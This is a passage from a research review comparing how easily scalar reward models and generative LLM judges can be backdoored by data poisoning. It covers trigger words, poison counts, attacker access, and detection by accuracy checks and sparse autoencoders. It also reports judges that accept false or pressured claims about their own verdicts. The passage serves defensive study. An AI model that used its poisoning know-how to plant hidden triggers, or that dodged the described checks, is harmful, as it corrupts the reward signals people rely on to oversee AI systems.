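With full access and 1% of the data poisoned, the attacker's model won 79 of 80 comparisons (98.8%). From this, Tong and colleagues estimate that an attacker could rig a judge by poisoning 2,400 questions and 900 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Those numbers are simply 1% of the site's 240,000 questions and 90,000 votes. Chatbot Arena ranks models by human votes, so the attack would apply only to a judge trained on its data, and only if the attacker could choose which records to alter.

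### Other base models and other parts of the record

The pointwise attack also works on models other than Mistral. With the rare word, full access and 10% poison, a judge based on Qwen1.5-7B-Chat gave top grades to 90.0% of answers and one based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 78.75%, compared with 93.75% for Mistral. Tong and colleagues call Llama the most robust of the three, but the difference between Llama and Mistral is only 12 answers out of 80 and could easily change with another training run. All three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't show how a much larger judge would behave.

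Clean accuracy is the same before and after poisoning for Qwen (27.5%) and Llama (36.25%). This is surprising because Mistral's accuracy varies so much between experiments. The Qwen judge was also not much better than random grading before poisoning, so it had little clean accuracy to lose.

The attacker can also put the trigger in a different part of the record. The researchers tested this on the Mistral judge.

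| Location of "cf" | Top grades after, % (0 before) | Average grade after | Clean accuracy after, % (42.5 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 93.75 | 4.90 | 45.0 |
| Instruction | 60.0 | 3.81 | 38.75 |
| Grading rubric | 67.5 | 4.44 | 43.75 |

These results confirm that a trigger in the instruction works on a pointwise judge, but it worked less well than one in the response. The poster ranks the instruction as the least vulnerable of the three, which fits the data better than the paper's claim that instructions are "just as vulnerable". A trigger in the instruction or the rubric would also be less useful in a contest, because contestants usually share both.

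### Whether the critique exposes the false grade

The attacker in *BadJudge* changes the grade to 5 but leaves the critique's criticism intact, so the critiques in the poisoned records contradict their grades. The success rates show that long critiques don't weaken the effect of a false grade enough to stop the attack. They don't measure whether the poisoned judge's own critiques also contradict its 5s or support them.

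Tong and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with five worked examples to check whether critiques and grades disagreed. They report that it flagged 26.25% of verdicts on answers with the rare word, 66.25% with the style trigger, 42.5% with the syntax trigger and 77.5% with no trigger. They conclude that the check can't distinguish poisoned verdicts from clean ones.

The check's prompt makes this conclusion doubtful. Under its opening instruction, the model should answer "yes" if the critique contradicts the grade. In the worked examples, however, "yes" is the answer for matching pairs and "no" is the answer for critical critiques paired with a 5. The closing question is whether the two are consistent, so "yes" again means a match. If the model followed the examples and the researchers counted each "yes" as an alarm, the results are reversed. In that case, the check caught 73.75% of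 the rare-word verdicts and raised a false alarm on 22.5% of the honest ones. It would have caught only 33.75% for the style trigger and 57.5% for the syntax trigger. Repeating the test with a corrected prompt would take little effort and could show whether written critiques give a generative judge an advantage over a scalar reward model.

Methods that look for suspicious words did poorly. One method removes each word in turn and measures how much more natural the sentence becomes. It flagged 93.75% of texts with the rare word, but also 82.5% of those without it. Another looks for words that cause abrupt changes in the model's internal states, and it missed every rare-word and style trigger. As a defence, the researchers recommend averaging the weights of a pointwise and a pairwise judge. This cut the rare word's success rate from 93.8% to 0% in pointwise grading, but only from 95.0% to 58.8%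 in pairwise judging.

### A safety classifier and a reranker

*BadJudge* includes two smaller experiments on models with other jobs. These could look like a comparison of generative judges and scalar reward models, because one of the models probably writes its verdict and the other probably computes a score.

The first model is a safety classifier that Tong and colleagues call Llama-3.1-1B-Guard. They don't describe its output layer, but models in Meta's Llama Guard family normally output "safe" or "unsafe" as text, like a generative judge that gives very short verdicts. With 10% of its training data poisoned, the classifier labelled as safe 82.87% of the toxic prompts that contained the trigger. Tong and colleagues give this figure as 89% in their abstract and 83.9% in a later passage, and Al Masoud and colleagues repeat both numbers in their review.

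The increase is smaller than it appears from any of these numbers, because the classifier already made the same mistake on 45.03% of toxic prompts before poisoning. Clean accuracy hardly changed, from 92.72% to 92.74%. But if the classifier also missed 45% of toxic prompts without the trigger, toxic prompts could make up at most about a sixth of the clean test set. The steady average could therefore hide a change in how well the classifier recognises toxic prompts without the trigger.

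*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025), which studied language models that sort security alerts, has a better baseline. Before fine-tuning, neither of its two base models ever labelled the targeted alerts as benign, so any such errors afterwards came from the training. But the base models got only 17% to 18% of ordinary alerts right, so a poisoned model could look much better than them and still fail completely on the attacker's target. To detect poisoning, a developer needs to compare the model with one trained on clean data, as Tong and colleagues do.

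The other experiment uses a reranker, which sorts documents by relevance to a search query. It is based on BERT, an older and much smaller language model that doesn't generate text, so it presumably scores each passage through an added head, which the paper doesn't describe either. The researchers put "cf" in 20,000 of 200,000 training passages and tested the model on 6,980 queries. The poisoned passage came first for 96.9% of them, compared with 0.687% for the clean model.

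The effect on clean performance is less clear. The researchers also report the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the rank of a chosen passage and counts zero if that passage is outside the top ten. It was 0.226 for the clean model and 0.205 for the poisoned one. These values most likely refer to the passage that answers the query. They can't refer to the poisoned passage, because first place for 96.9% of the queries would give an average of at least 0.969. The ranked lists probably excluded the poisoned passage, which would otherwise push a correct passage from first place to second and halve its contribution. If so, poisoning made ordinary ranking about 9% worse.

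The model with a scoring head seems to have lost some clean performance, while the one that writes a word lost none. This is poor evidence about the two designs, since the models also differ in size, task and measure of accuracy. The designs may not differ much when the verdict is one word. As *AdvJudge-Zero* points out, a judge's choice between "yes" and "no" depends on a single linear calculation on one internal state, and a scalar output head does the same kind of calculation.

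### Judges that reason before grading

Newer generative judges often produce a long chain of reasoning before their verdict, and Wang and colleagues train theirs by reinforcement learning. The judges in *BadJudge* also write critiques, but they learned by imitating finished examples. No published study appears to have repeated the attack on a judge trained to reason, so we have to infer the attack's effect on current judges from related work.

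Longer reasoning may not help a judge notice that a vague answer doesn't deserve a 5. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) planted a backdoor in a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which then produced harmful content when the trigger was present. The attack worked more often when the model reasoned for longer, and its success rate reached 87.0% for chains of more than 1,500 tokens. The model placed the harmful content at the end of its reasoning, which is also where a judge gives its grade. However, the experiment tested a model that answers questions, and the attacker wanted harmful text instead of a false grade.

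Reasoning doesn't reliably protect unpoisoned judges from trivial strings either. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, such strings still fooled judges when they reasoned step by step or took a majority vote over several verdicts. Training on examples of the trick helped much more, but developers can't prepare examples of a secret trigger that no one has discovered.

A replication would have to examine the judge's reasoning as well as its grade. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) separately measured how often a backdoor appeared in a model's reasoning and in its final answer. In a judge, the same two measurements would distinguish faulty reasoning that supports a false 5 from sound reasoning that contradicts it. A reviewer could catch a contradiction by comparing the reasoning with the grade, but would have to reassess the response itself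 to catch faulty reasoning that supports the grade.

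## Poison counts for the two kinds on a common scale

Rando and Tramèr reversed most of a scalar reward model's rankings by poisoning 0.5% of its training data, and Tong and colleagues corrupted a generative judge by poisoning 1%. The training sets differ in size. Rando and Tramèr's SUDO experiment used about 42,500 conversations, so 0.5% comes to 212 examples. Tong and colleagues trained each judge on the first 100,000 records of its dataset, so 1% comes to 1,000. The attack on the judge therefore used twice the poison rate but nearly five times as many poisoned examples.

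The table below lists the main attacks on scalar reward models and generative judges. Apart from the SUDO rows, the scalar results come from three sources. Wu and colleagues promoted one response; Wang, Wu and colleagues favoured longer answers; and Baumgärtner and colleagues injected opinions about a company or group. The judge results all come from Tong and colleagues and use the trigger "cf". The last two columns give percentages before and after poisoning.

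| Attack | Training examples | Poison rate | Poison count | What the attacker controls | Trigger location | Success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, SUDO | 42,500 | 0.5% | 212 | Prompts and labels, random records | Prompt | Rejected response wins: 26.7, 57.5 | 73.1, 74.5 |
| Scalar, SUDO | 42,500 | 10% | 4,253 | Prompts and labels, random records | Prompt | Rejected response wins: 26.7, 72.8 | 73.1, 74.1 |
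| Scalar, one response promoted | 30,000 | 0.3% | 90 | Labels, chosen records | None | Target beats the others: 0, 100 | Barely fell |
| Scalar, longer answers | 330,000 | 5% | 16,500 | Labels, chosen records | None | Longer response wins: 41.5, 50.2 | 69.9, 69.0 (safety) |
| Scalar, injected opinions | 43,835 | 4.6% | 2,000 | Whole new pairs | None | Wanted mention wins: 22.2, 87.8 | About 72 to 73 |
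| Pointwise judge | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | Inputs and grades, chosen records | Response | Top grade: 2.5, 76.3 | 45.0, 22.5 |
| Pointwise judge | 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 | Inputs and grades, random records | Response | Top grade: 0, 25.0 | 42.5, 46.2 |
| Pointwise judge | 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 | Inputs and grades, chosen records | Response | Top grade: 0, 93.8 | 42.5, 45.0 |
| Pointwise judge | 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 | Inputs and grades, chosen records | Instruction | Top grade: 0, 60.0 | 42.5, 38.8 |
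| Pairwise judge | 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 | Inputs and verdicts, random records | Response | Attacker's model wins: 27.5, 25.0 | 78.8, 43.8 |
| Pairwise judge | 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 | Inputs and verdicts, chosen records | Response | Attacker's model wins: 22.5, 95.0 | 78.8, 53.8 |

Neither the rate nor the count predicts success across these rows, even within one kind of model. Among the judges, 10,000 poisoned records produced results ranging from no gain to a near-certain win.

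### Matching the attacker's access

The attackers had different powers, so the gap between 212 examples for the scalar model and 1,000 for the judge doesn't necessarily mean the scalar model is almost five times as easy to poison. Rando and Tramèr picked conversations at random, while the attacker who poisoned 1% of the judge's data searched the whole dataset for records graded below 5.

Rando and Tramèr's "oracle" attacker, who poisons the most clear-cut pairs, is a fairer comparison. The earlier formula converts the accuracies from this attack into a share of reversed rankings. With 3% oracle poison, accuracy was 73.3% without the trigger and 29.0% with it, so the trigger reversed about 95% of the rankings. The next table gives this share for the 7B scalar model.

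| How the attacker picks records | Scalar model: rankings reversed | Pointwise judge: answers graded 5 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 65% with 212 examples, 97% with 4,253 | 25% with 10,000 |
| By choice | 52% with 212, 63% with about 425, 95% with about 1,276 | 76% with 1,000, 95% with 5,000 |

The scalar model looks far weaker than the judge when both attackers pick their records at random. Most of that gap disappears when both choose their records deliberately, because about 1,000 examples are then enough for a strong effect on either kind.

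Both comparisons have a flaw. The judge's resistance to random poisoning depends on the trigger. With the same access and the same 10,000 records, Tong and colleagues' biblical-style trigger earned 85% of answers a score of 5. The result with 1,000 chosen records may overstate how easy the judge is to poison, if training gave the poisoned records the extra weight in their printed objective.

When the trigger is in the prompt for both kinds, the scalar model surprisingly seems easier to poison. With "cf" in the instruction, 10,000 chosen records led the pointwise judge to give a 5 to 60% of answers. With SUDO in the prompt, 4,253 chosen conversations reversed about 98% of the scalar model's rankings. A constant bonus for triggered prompts cancels in the scalar model's training loss but not in the judge's, which suggests that the judge would be easier to poison, though this difference may hardly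 matter in practice. The base models, datasets and definitions of success also differ, so the result is weak evidence about the losses themselves.

### A reversed pair and a top grade

A reversal requires only that the worse response score higher than the better one, by any margin. If the vague sky answer beats the good one by 0.01, the attack has succeeded on that pair. A top grade requires the judge to give a single response a 5 on a scale of 1 to 5. Raising a response from 1 to 4 therefore counts as a failure, even though a 4 would beat most honest answers in that test.

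The judge poisoned at random, for example, gave 25% of the triggered answers a grade of 5, and the average grade was 2.96. The other 75% must have averaged about 2.3, compared with 1.35 for all answers before poisoning. The trigger therefore also raised grades substantially among answers that did not count as successes, and a measure based on rankings would probably have made this attack look much stronger.

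A top grade can also achieve less than a reversal, since a triggered answer can only tie with an honest competitor's answer that deserves a 5. Even studies of scalar models differ in how they treat ties and errors. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* counts a tie as a successful reversal and skips pairs that the model ranks wrongly without the trigger, while Rando and Tramèr's accuracy figures include those pairs.

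The pairwise judge's result is the closest match to a reversed ranking, because the judge also chooses between two responses. With 1,000 chosen records, the attacker's model won 98.8% of its comparisons. On this measure, the judge seems at least as easy to poison as the scalar model, where about 1,276 chosen conversations reversed 95% of rankings. The attack on the pairwise judge failed completely with 10,000 random records, so which kind is easier to poison depends on the attacker's access, even when the measures are similar.

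### The lowest rate tested is not a threshold

The smallest counts tested in each pair of experiments were 212 and 1,000. Both worked, so each is only an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples required. These limits don't show which kind requires fewer, since the scalar model might require 150 and the judge 40, or the reverse.

The results near the bottom of each range suggest that the true thresholds are lower. An attack close to its threshold should normally gain a lot from twice as many poisoned examples, but neither attack did. Doubling the scalar model's poison from 212 to about 425 conversations barely changed its triggered accuracy (42.5% to 42.3%). Doubling the judge's poison from 1,000 to 2,000 records lowered the attack's success rate from 76.3% to 67.5%, probably by chance.

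An experiment can locate a threshold only if it tests one count that fails and a larger one that works. Rando and Tramèr's attack on a single topic comes close, because it failed to push accuracy below 50% with 212 conversations and succeeded with about 425. Tong and colleagues tested no rate below 1%, so there is no comparable pair of counts for the judge.

### Does the size of the clean dataset matter?

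Converting rates to counts helps only if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount of text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which contained a trigger followed by random gibberish. With three runs of each combination, they trained 72 models in total.

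The trigger made models of every size produce gibberish with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the rate fell more than twentyfold while the count that worked stayed the same.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in supervised fine-tuning. They taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the attack passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. A formula fitted to those results relates the success rate $S$ to the poison count $k$ and the dataset size $N$:

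$$S = 0.86\, N^{-0.86^{k}}$$

For 50% success, the formula gives about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same points, so the exact numbers matter less than how slowly the count grows with dataset size.

The Llama experiment is a weaker test than it first appears. For every poisoned example, the researchers included one harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. All the extra clean data was harmless instructions, so enlarging the dataset added no honest examples about harmful requests, whereas a larger preference dataset would normally contain more of them. The German experiment is more convincing because its clean examples were the same sort of questions as the poisoned ones.

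In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) also found that attack success in supervised fine-tuning levelled off after about 50 poisoned examples, with datasets of both 1,000 and 10,000 examples.

Rate remains the better unit for false labels without a trigger, because honest labels directly contradict them. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment that swapped randomly chosen labels in HH-RLHF and trained scalar reward models on the result. Halving the average reward margin took 16.3% false labels for the small DeBERTa model and 32.6% for the larger Gemma-2-2B. The same number of random swaps would do less damage if the dataset were doubled with honest labels.

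### How the effect grows with the rate

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, poisoned HH-RLHF so that a policy would mention a chosen name, such as Tesla, whenever the prompt ended with "What do you think?". They trained the policy by DPO. As they raised the poison rate $r$ from 0.01% to 5%, the logarithm of the name's frequency $f$ rose roughly in a straight line. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, the fit was

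$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

If this is a natural logarithm, each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. The formula then gives 0.06% with no poison, 0.25% at a rate of 1%, and 4.5% at 3%, which is close to the 5.6-point increase that Fu and colleagues measured in their main experiment.

The paper concludes that even a minimal amount of poison can change behaviour substantially. Its formula suggests otherwise for this trigger, because a poison rate of 0.1% raises the frequency only from about 0.06% to 0.07%. The formula also can't hold everywhere, because for the same model and the name Trump, where the fit was poorer, it predicts a frequency of about 189% at a poison rate of 3%.

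This result is consistent with Souly and colleagues' near-constant count. Fu and colleagues used one dataset for the fit, so the poisoning rate and count rose together, and a relationship that is linear in the rate is also linear in the count. They measured how quickly an attack strengthens as poison increases, while Souly and colleagues tested what happens as clean data increases.

*PoisonBench* also shows that the effect of a given poison rate depends heavily on the trigger. With 3% poison and Llama-3-8B, "What do you think?" raised mentions of Tesla by 5.6 points, "please" by 6.7, and SUDO by 96.6. One reason may be that ordinary prompts contain "please" but almost never contain SUDO.

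The base model mattered almost as much. With the same data and rate, the increase averaged over four names ranged from 0.7 points for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9 for Qwen-1.5-14B. This spread is a serious problem for comparing a scalar model built on LLaMA-2 with a judge built on Mistral, because the base model alone could account for a difference in poison count.

### Ten examples in a thousand

An attack on instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning on many kinds of task, used even fewer poisoned examples. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones and fine-tuned 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The poisoned examples made the models insert a chosen year, animal, place or person's name when they performed a specific task, such as writing a poem from a title. The attack needs no trigger word, because the task activates the behaviour.

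In their most vulnerable configurations, 11 of the 12 models inserted the attacker's content in more than 70% of answers. The average over all models and configurations was 38.8%, so the higher figure describes a well-designed attack. Repeating the content five times in each poisoned answer roughly doubled the success rate compared with a single mention. The ten poisoned examples also had more influence than their number suggests, because each model trained on them six times and saw no clean examples of the target tasks, such as writing a poem from a title.

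The training method affected the success rate more than model size did. The average success rate was 4.7% with full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, and 43.1% with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. Sun, Suri and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning dilutes the poison, but their LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times as high. Souly and colleagues found that the learning rate alone can have a large effect. When they lowered the learning rate setting for GPT-3.5-turbo from 16 to 1, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90.

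In *BadJudge*, Tong and colleagues fully fine-tuned their judges with the same low learning rate that *PoisonForge* used for full fine-tuning, and made one pass through the data instead of six. Ten examples would probably not have been enough to corrupt those judges.

*PoisonForge* also has some evidence on whether a long critique protects a judge from a false grade. When the poisoned answers mentioned a fixed name or word once, the success rate fell from 33.7% for answers of about 100 words to 11.4% for answers of about 1,000. Computing the loss over the instruction as well as the answer also reduced success, from 38.6% to 17.7%. Both results fit the idea that extra tokens dilute a small false signal. But a judge's grade always appears in the same place and format, which should make it easier to learn than a name somewhere in a long story.

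### From language models to reward models

None of the three studies poisoned a reward model. Souly and colleagues mainly studied pretraining, with smaller experiments on supervised fine-tuning. *PoisonForge* covers instruction tuning, and *PoisonBench* trains a policy on preference pairs.

Applying the supervised fine-tuning results to a generative judge requires a fairly small extrapolation when the judge learns by imitating written verdicts, as in *BadJudge*. The loss is the same, and a grade is a simpler output than a paragraph of German. If the range of 50 to 90 poisoned examples carried over, the judge's threshold would be less than a tenth of the smallest count that Tong and colleagues tried. This estimate assumes a similar learning rate, a rare trigger and poisoned records scattered through the training data. The last condition matters because Souly and colleagues found that a long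 run of clean fine-tuning after the poison could almost entirely remove the backdoor. A judge trained by reinforcement learning requires a larger extrapolation, because it has to produce the false grade itself before training can reward it.

For a scalar reward model, one must also assume that a new output head trained on differences between rewards learns a trigger about as efficiently as a model trained to predict words. The losses make this plausible, but no experiment has kept the poison count fixed while enlarging the clean preference dataset. Baumgärtner and colleagues come closest with their two datasets, SHP and HH-RLHF. SHP had less than a quarter of HH-RLHF's poison rate and less than twice as many injected pairs, yet the final success rates were nearly equal. This is consistent with the required poison count being nearly constant, although the clean SHP model already favoured most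 of the responses the attacker wanted.

If the count matters rather than the share, the 212 SUDO conversations would be about as dangerous in a dataset of a million comparisons, where they would make up only 0.02%. This would apply to the reward model's rankings but not necessarily to the policy, which also needs enough triggered prompts during reinforcement learning.

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have poisoned both kinds of reward model on the same data. In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues trained both kinds from the same 3B base model and the same preference labels, so a poisoned version would need few changes. That experiment would put one trigger in the same responses for both models, give the attacker the same access to each, and count how often the worse response wins. Running it with 25, 100, 250 and 1,000 poisoned pairs, in a small dataset and one ten times as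 large, would show which kind can be poisoned with fewer examples and whether that number grows with the amount of clean data.

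## Whether accuracy tests and internal inspection reveal the poison

An attack works only if nobody notices it, however few examples it needs. The obvious check is accuracy on held-out pairs, but this did not reveal the SUDO backdoor even with 4,253 false labels. *Aligning to Illusions*, by Wenbin Wu of Cambridge Judge Business School, tests whether accuracy better reveals labels flipped at random, and whether the people and models that produce labels would detect a change.

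### Who notices a swapped choice

Wenbin Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. On four of the 20 trials, Wu presented the response the person had just rejected as their choice on the next page and asked them to justify it. People objected in 18 of the 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four swaps. One participant chose a response that used the planet Venus to explain the name "morning star", then praised the rejected response, which called Lucifer itself a planet, as "specific and accurate".

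The swaps were easy to miss because the page showed only one response, whereas professional annotation tools often show both. The written reasons gave more evidence of the swaps than the objections did. In 69 cases, the reason fitted the response the person had originally chosen. Comparing reasons with recorded labels could have exposed up to 87 of the 200 swaps.

Fifteen off-the-shelf language models then judged 200 pairs of responses each. After a judge had chosen a response and explained why, the next message calmly stated that it had chosen the other one. Nine judges accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time. They were more likely to accept it when their original preference was weak.

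Writing out reasons also helped the judges reject the false statement. When their first answer was only a label, four of the fifteen judges accepted the statement significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six judges still rejected nearly every false statement, although the paper's abstract presents a jump as large as DeepSeek-R1's as the general result. Pressure had a much broader effect. When the message correctly named the judge's choice but called the other response much better and asked for a second look, the median judge gave in 91.4% of the time.

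Nobody had poisoned these judges, so the results concern altered records rather than backdoors. The results suggest that a developer who asks a judge to confirm its stored verdicts should also store its reasons and avoid hinting at the answer.

### Random flips reduce confidence before accuracy

For the main experiment, Wenbin Wu flipped randomly chosen labels among HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs and trained scalar reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss, using DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). The table shows DeBERTa's results on 8,552 test pairs. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which a standard statistical test could tell a corrupted model from a clean one.

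| Labels flipped | Accuracy lost, points | Rankings that differ from the clean model's | Corruption detected by comparison with a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11.3% | 64% |
| 20% | 2.5 | – | 100% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20.4% | 100% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 43.7% | 100% |

With 16,080 false labels, the model lost less than one point of accuracy, or about 77 test pairs. A developer would probably attribute such a small drop to chance. The average reward margin was more sensitive, halving when 16.3% of labels were flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma-2-2B.

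A short calculation shows why the margin moves first. Suppose annotators prefer response A with probability $q$, and someone then flips a random share $p$ of the labels. The share of labels that favour A becomes

$$q' = q(1-p) + (1-q)p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2p)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The flips pull the share towards one half, but A keeps its majority as long as $p$ is below 50%. The ideal margin is $\ln\big(q'/(1-q')\big)$. If $q$ is 0.9, the margin is 2.20 with clean labels, 1.52 with 10% flipped and 0.66 with 30% flipped. A scores higher in all three cases, so accuracy doesn't change, although the model is far less confident. In practice, some accuracy is lost because random error can reverse a small margin more easily.

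In this example the margin halves at about 19%, close to the result for DeBERTa. But the formula can't produce a figure above 25%, so it doesn't explain Gemma-2-2B. One pass through the data at a low learning rate may have kept that model from reaching its ideal margins even with clean labels.

Margins are useful only if the developer has something to compare them with. The statistical tests in the study require either a model trained on clean labels or several models trained on each version of the data, and developers rarely have either. Wenbin Wu points to UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset with a scoring bug. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by reading the data, months after the dataset was released.

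Earlier work had shown that random label flips have little effect on accuracy. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four preference datasets and concluded that performance holds up until 30% to 40% of the labels are wrong.

Their figures vary more than that. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 78.9% (Llama2-7B on HH-RLHF) and 95.4% of their best accuracy. If Llama2-7B's best accuracy was around 70%, its accuracy fell to about 55%, not far above guessing. The 350-million-parameter model kept 88.6% on the same data, which counts against Wenbin Wu's suggestion that larger reward models may tolerate more corruption.

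The 2024 study also found that predictions moved towards 50% as the noise increased, instead of reversing. On UltraFeedback, with 30% of the labels corrupted, this lowered the calibration error (the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right) from 0.183 to 0.086. A developer who tracked calibration would have seen an apparent improvement.

### Close pairs and best-of-N

Targeted label flips can do more damage than random ones. Wenbin Wu also flipped 30% of the labels based on reward margin, choosing either the pairs with the largest margins or those with the smallest. After the large-margin flips, DeBERTa disagreed with its clean counterpart on 23% of test pairs, about as often as after random flips. Flipping the small-margin pairs raised this to 40%, nearly as high as the 43.7% for a model trained on completely random labels.

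The paper's explanation is that close pairs supply a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns. The Bradley–Terry loss partly supports this, because close pairs produce larger gradients than clear-cut ones when the labels are honest. But when labels are flipped, clear-cut pairs produce the largest gradients, so the loss alone would suggest that flipping their labels does the most harm.

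Another possible reason is that clear-cut pairs look different from the rest, so the model can learn their false labels as exceptions and go on ranking ordinary pairs as before. At the lowest poison rate, Rando and Tramèr's "oracle" attack, which also poisoned clear-cut pairs, likewise did worse than its large gradients would suggest. Close pairs have a further advantage for a saboteur who only wants a worse reward model, because their false labels have a low training loss and look like honest disagreement.

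Wenbin Wu used best-of-N selection to test how corrupted rewards affect the answers users receive. A small Google model, Gemma-3n-E4B, wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. A clean reward model then graded the picks. Choosing with a clean model raised this grade by 0.335 over a random pick. The gain shrank as corruption increased and vanished when half the labels were flipped.

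The corrupted models' own scores did not reveal the poisoning. Each model's top score rose as it chose from more candidates, even when its picks were no better than random. This follows from taking the maximum of a larger set, so a rising reward during selection is poor evidence of improvement. The grader was a clean reward model trained on HH-RLHF, so the experiment measures how far selection drifted from that model's preferences, which may differ from people's.

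#### Why a backdoor would escape these checks

Random label flips affect all pairs alike, so they shrink every margin, whereas a backdoor confines the false labels to pairs that contain its trigger. A backdoor can therefore leave both accuracy and average margins on ordinary test pairs unchanged, and comparing the model with a clean one wouldn't reveal it unless the test included the trigger.

The study also did not train a generative judge on flipped labels. A judge that answers with one letter should behave similarly, because the gap between its two logits serves the same function as the reward margin. Judges that write critiques or are trained with reinforcement learning could respond differently. *BadJudge* offers little guidance because clean accuracy varied erratically in its small tests.

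### Sparse features in scalar reward models

If ordinary test scores hide a backdoor, the model's internal states might still reveal it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* tests this on four scalar reward models, including Rando and Tramèr's released 7B model with 10% poison. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an internal state as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given input. For an internal state $h$, it computes features $z$ and then tries to rebuild $h$ from them:

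$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the size of the features:

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The penalty makes the network use only a few features at a time. Ideally, each feature then stands for one recognisable thing, such as a refusal or a warning phrase. The researchers used 16,384 features and trained the autoencoders on about 16 million tokens of HH-RLHF.

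To detect an attack, the researchers averaged the features over each response and took the absolute difference between the two responses in a pair. They trained a small classifier on 70% of the examples to tell ordinary pairs from pairs whose ranking an attack had reversed, then tested it on the rest. Besides SUDO, they tried paraphrases aimed at the words that most affected the reward, and stock phrases such as a warning added to the better response and an endorsement added to the worse one. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on the poisoned model, where guessing would score about 50%.

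| What reversed the ranking | Test data | Raw internal states | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUDO in the prompt | HH-RLHF | 54.3% | 92.7% |
| SUDO in the prompt | TruthfulQA | 88.7% | 99.3% |
| Paraphrase | HH-RLHF | 51.4% | 92.7% |
| Stock phrases | HH-RLHF | 73.6% | 98.2% |

The gap on HH-RLHF is large, and simpler classifiers on the raw states did no better with SUDO. However, the subtraction may explain part of the raw states' failure. Both responses share a prompt, so subtracting tends to cancel any signal that only marks SUDO's presence in both. A detector applied to each response separately might find the trigger in the raw states too.

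#### Switching the backdoor off

The same features can undo the reversal. For each feature $j$, the researchers measured how much its average activation rises when the trigger is present:

$$\text{score}(j) = \mathbb{E}[z_j \text{ with the trigger}] - \mathbb{E}[z_j \text{ without it}]$$

They then suppressed the 200 features with the largest rise. The next table compares this with other repairs on HH-RLHF, using only pairs that the model ranks correctly without SUDO and wrongly with it.

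| Repair | Correct without SUDO, after repair | Correct with SUDO, after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract an average difference from the raw states | 98.1% | 0.8% |
| Suppress 200 random features | 95.8% | 14.1% |
| Suppress the 200 selected features | 95.6% | 95.1% |
| Learn a correction to the reward from all features | 97.7% | 21.3% |

The control with random features shows that the repair depends on finding the right features, not just on disturbing the model. The repair lowered the poisoned model's RewardBench 2 score by only half a point, but that score was already low. In the stronger Qwen3-4B reward model, suppressing the features linked to paraphrases cut the score from 83.0% to 59.6%, so repairing a good reward model could reduce its accuracy much more.

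The method's main limitation is that it needs examples of the attack. To find the features, a developer must run the same inputs with and without the trigger, which is impossible without knowing that the trigger is SUDO. The researchers tested whether detectors recognise unfamiliar variants, using an unpoisoned 8B reward model. Accuracy fell from 93.9% to 83.1% with new stock phrases, and from 94.6% to 72.5% when a different language model wrote the paraphrases. They did not test an unfamiliar trigger word. The method is therefore better suited to confirming and repairing a suspected backdoor than to discovering an unknown one.

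### Hidden behaviour in generative models

In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria Paris applied sparse autoencoders to generative models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, in which triggers cause a switch from English to French or German. Sparse features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the switch. Suppressing some later features could stop it. An auditor who finds a feature that responds to a trigger may therefore still have to find others to disable the backdoor. Like the reward-model study, this one began with known triggers.

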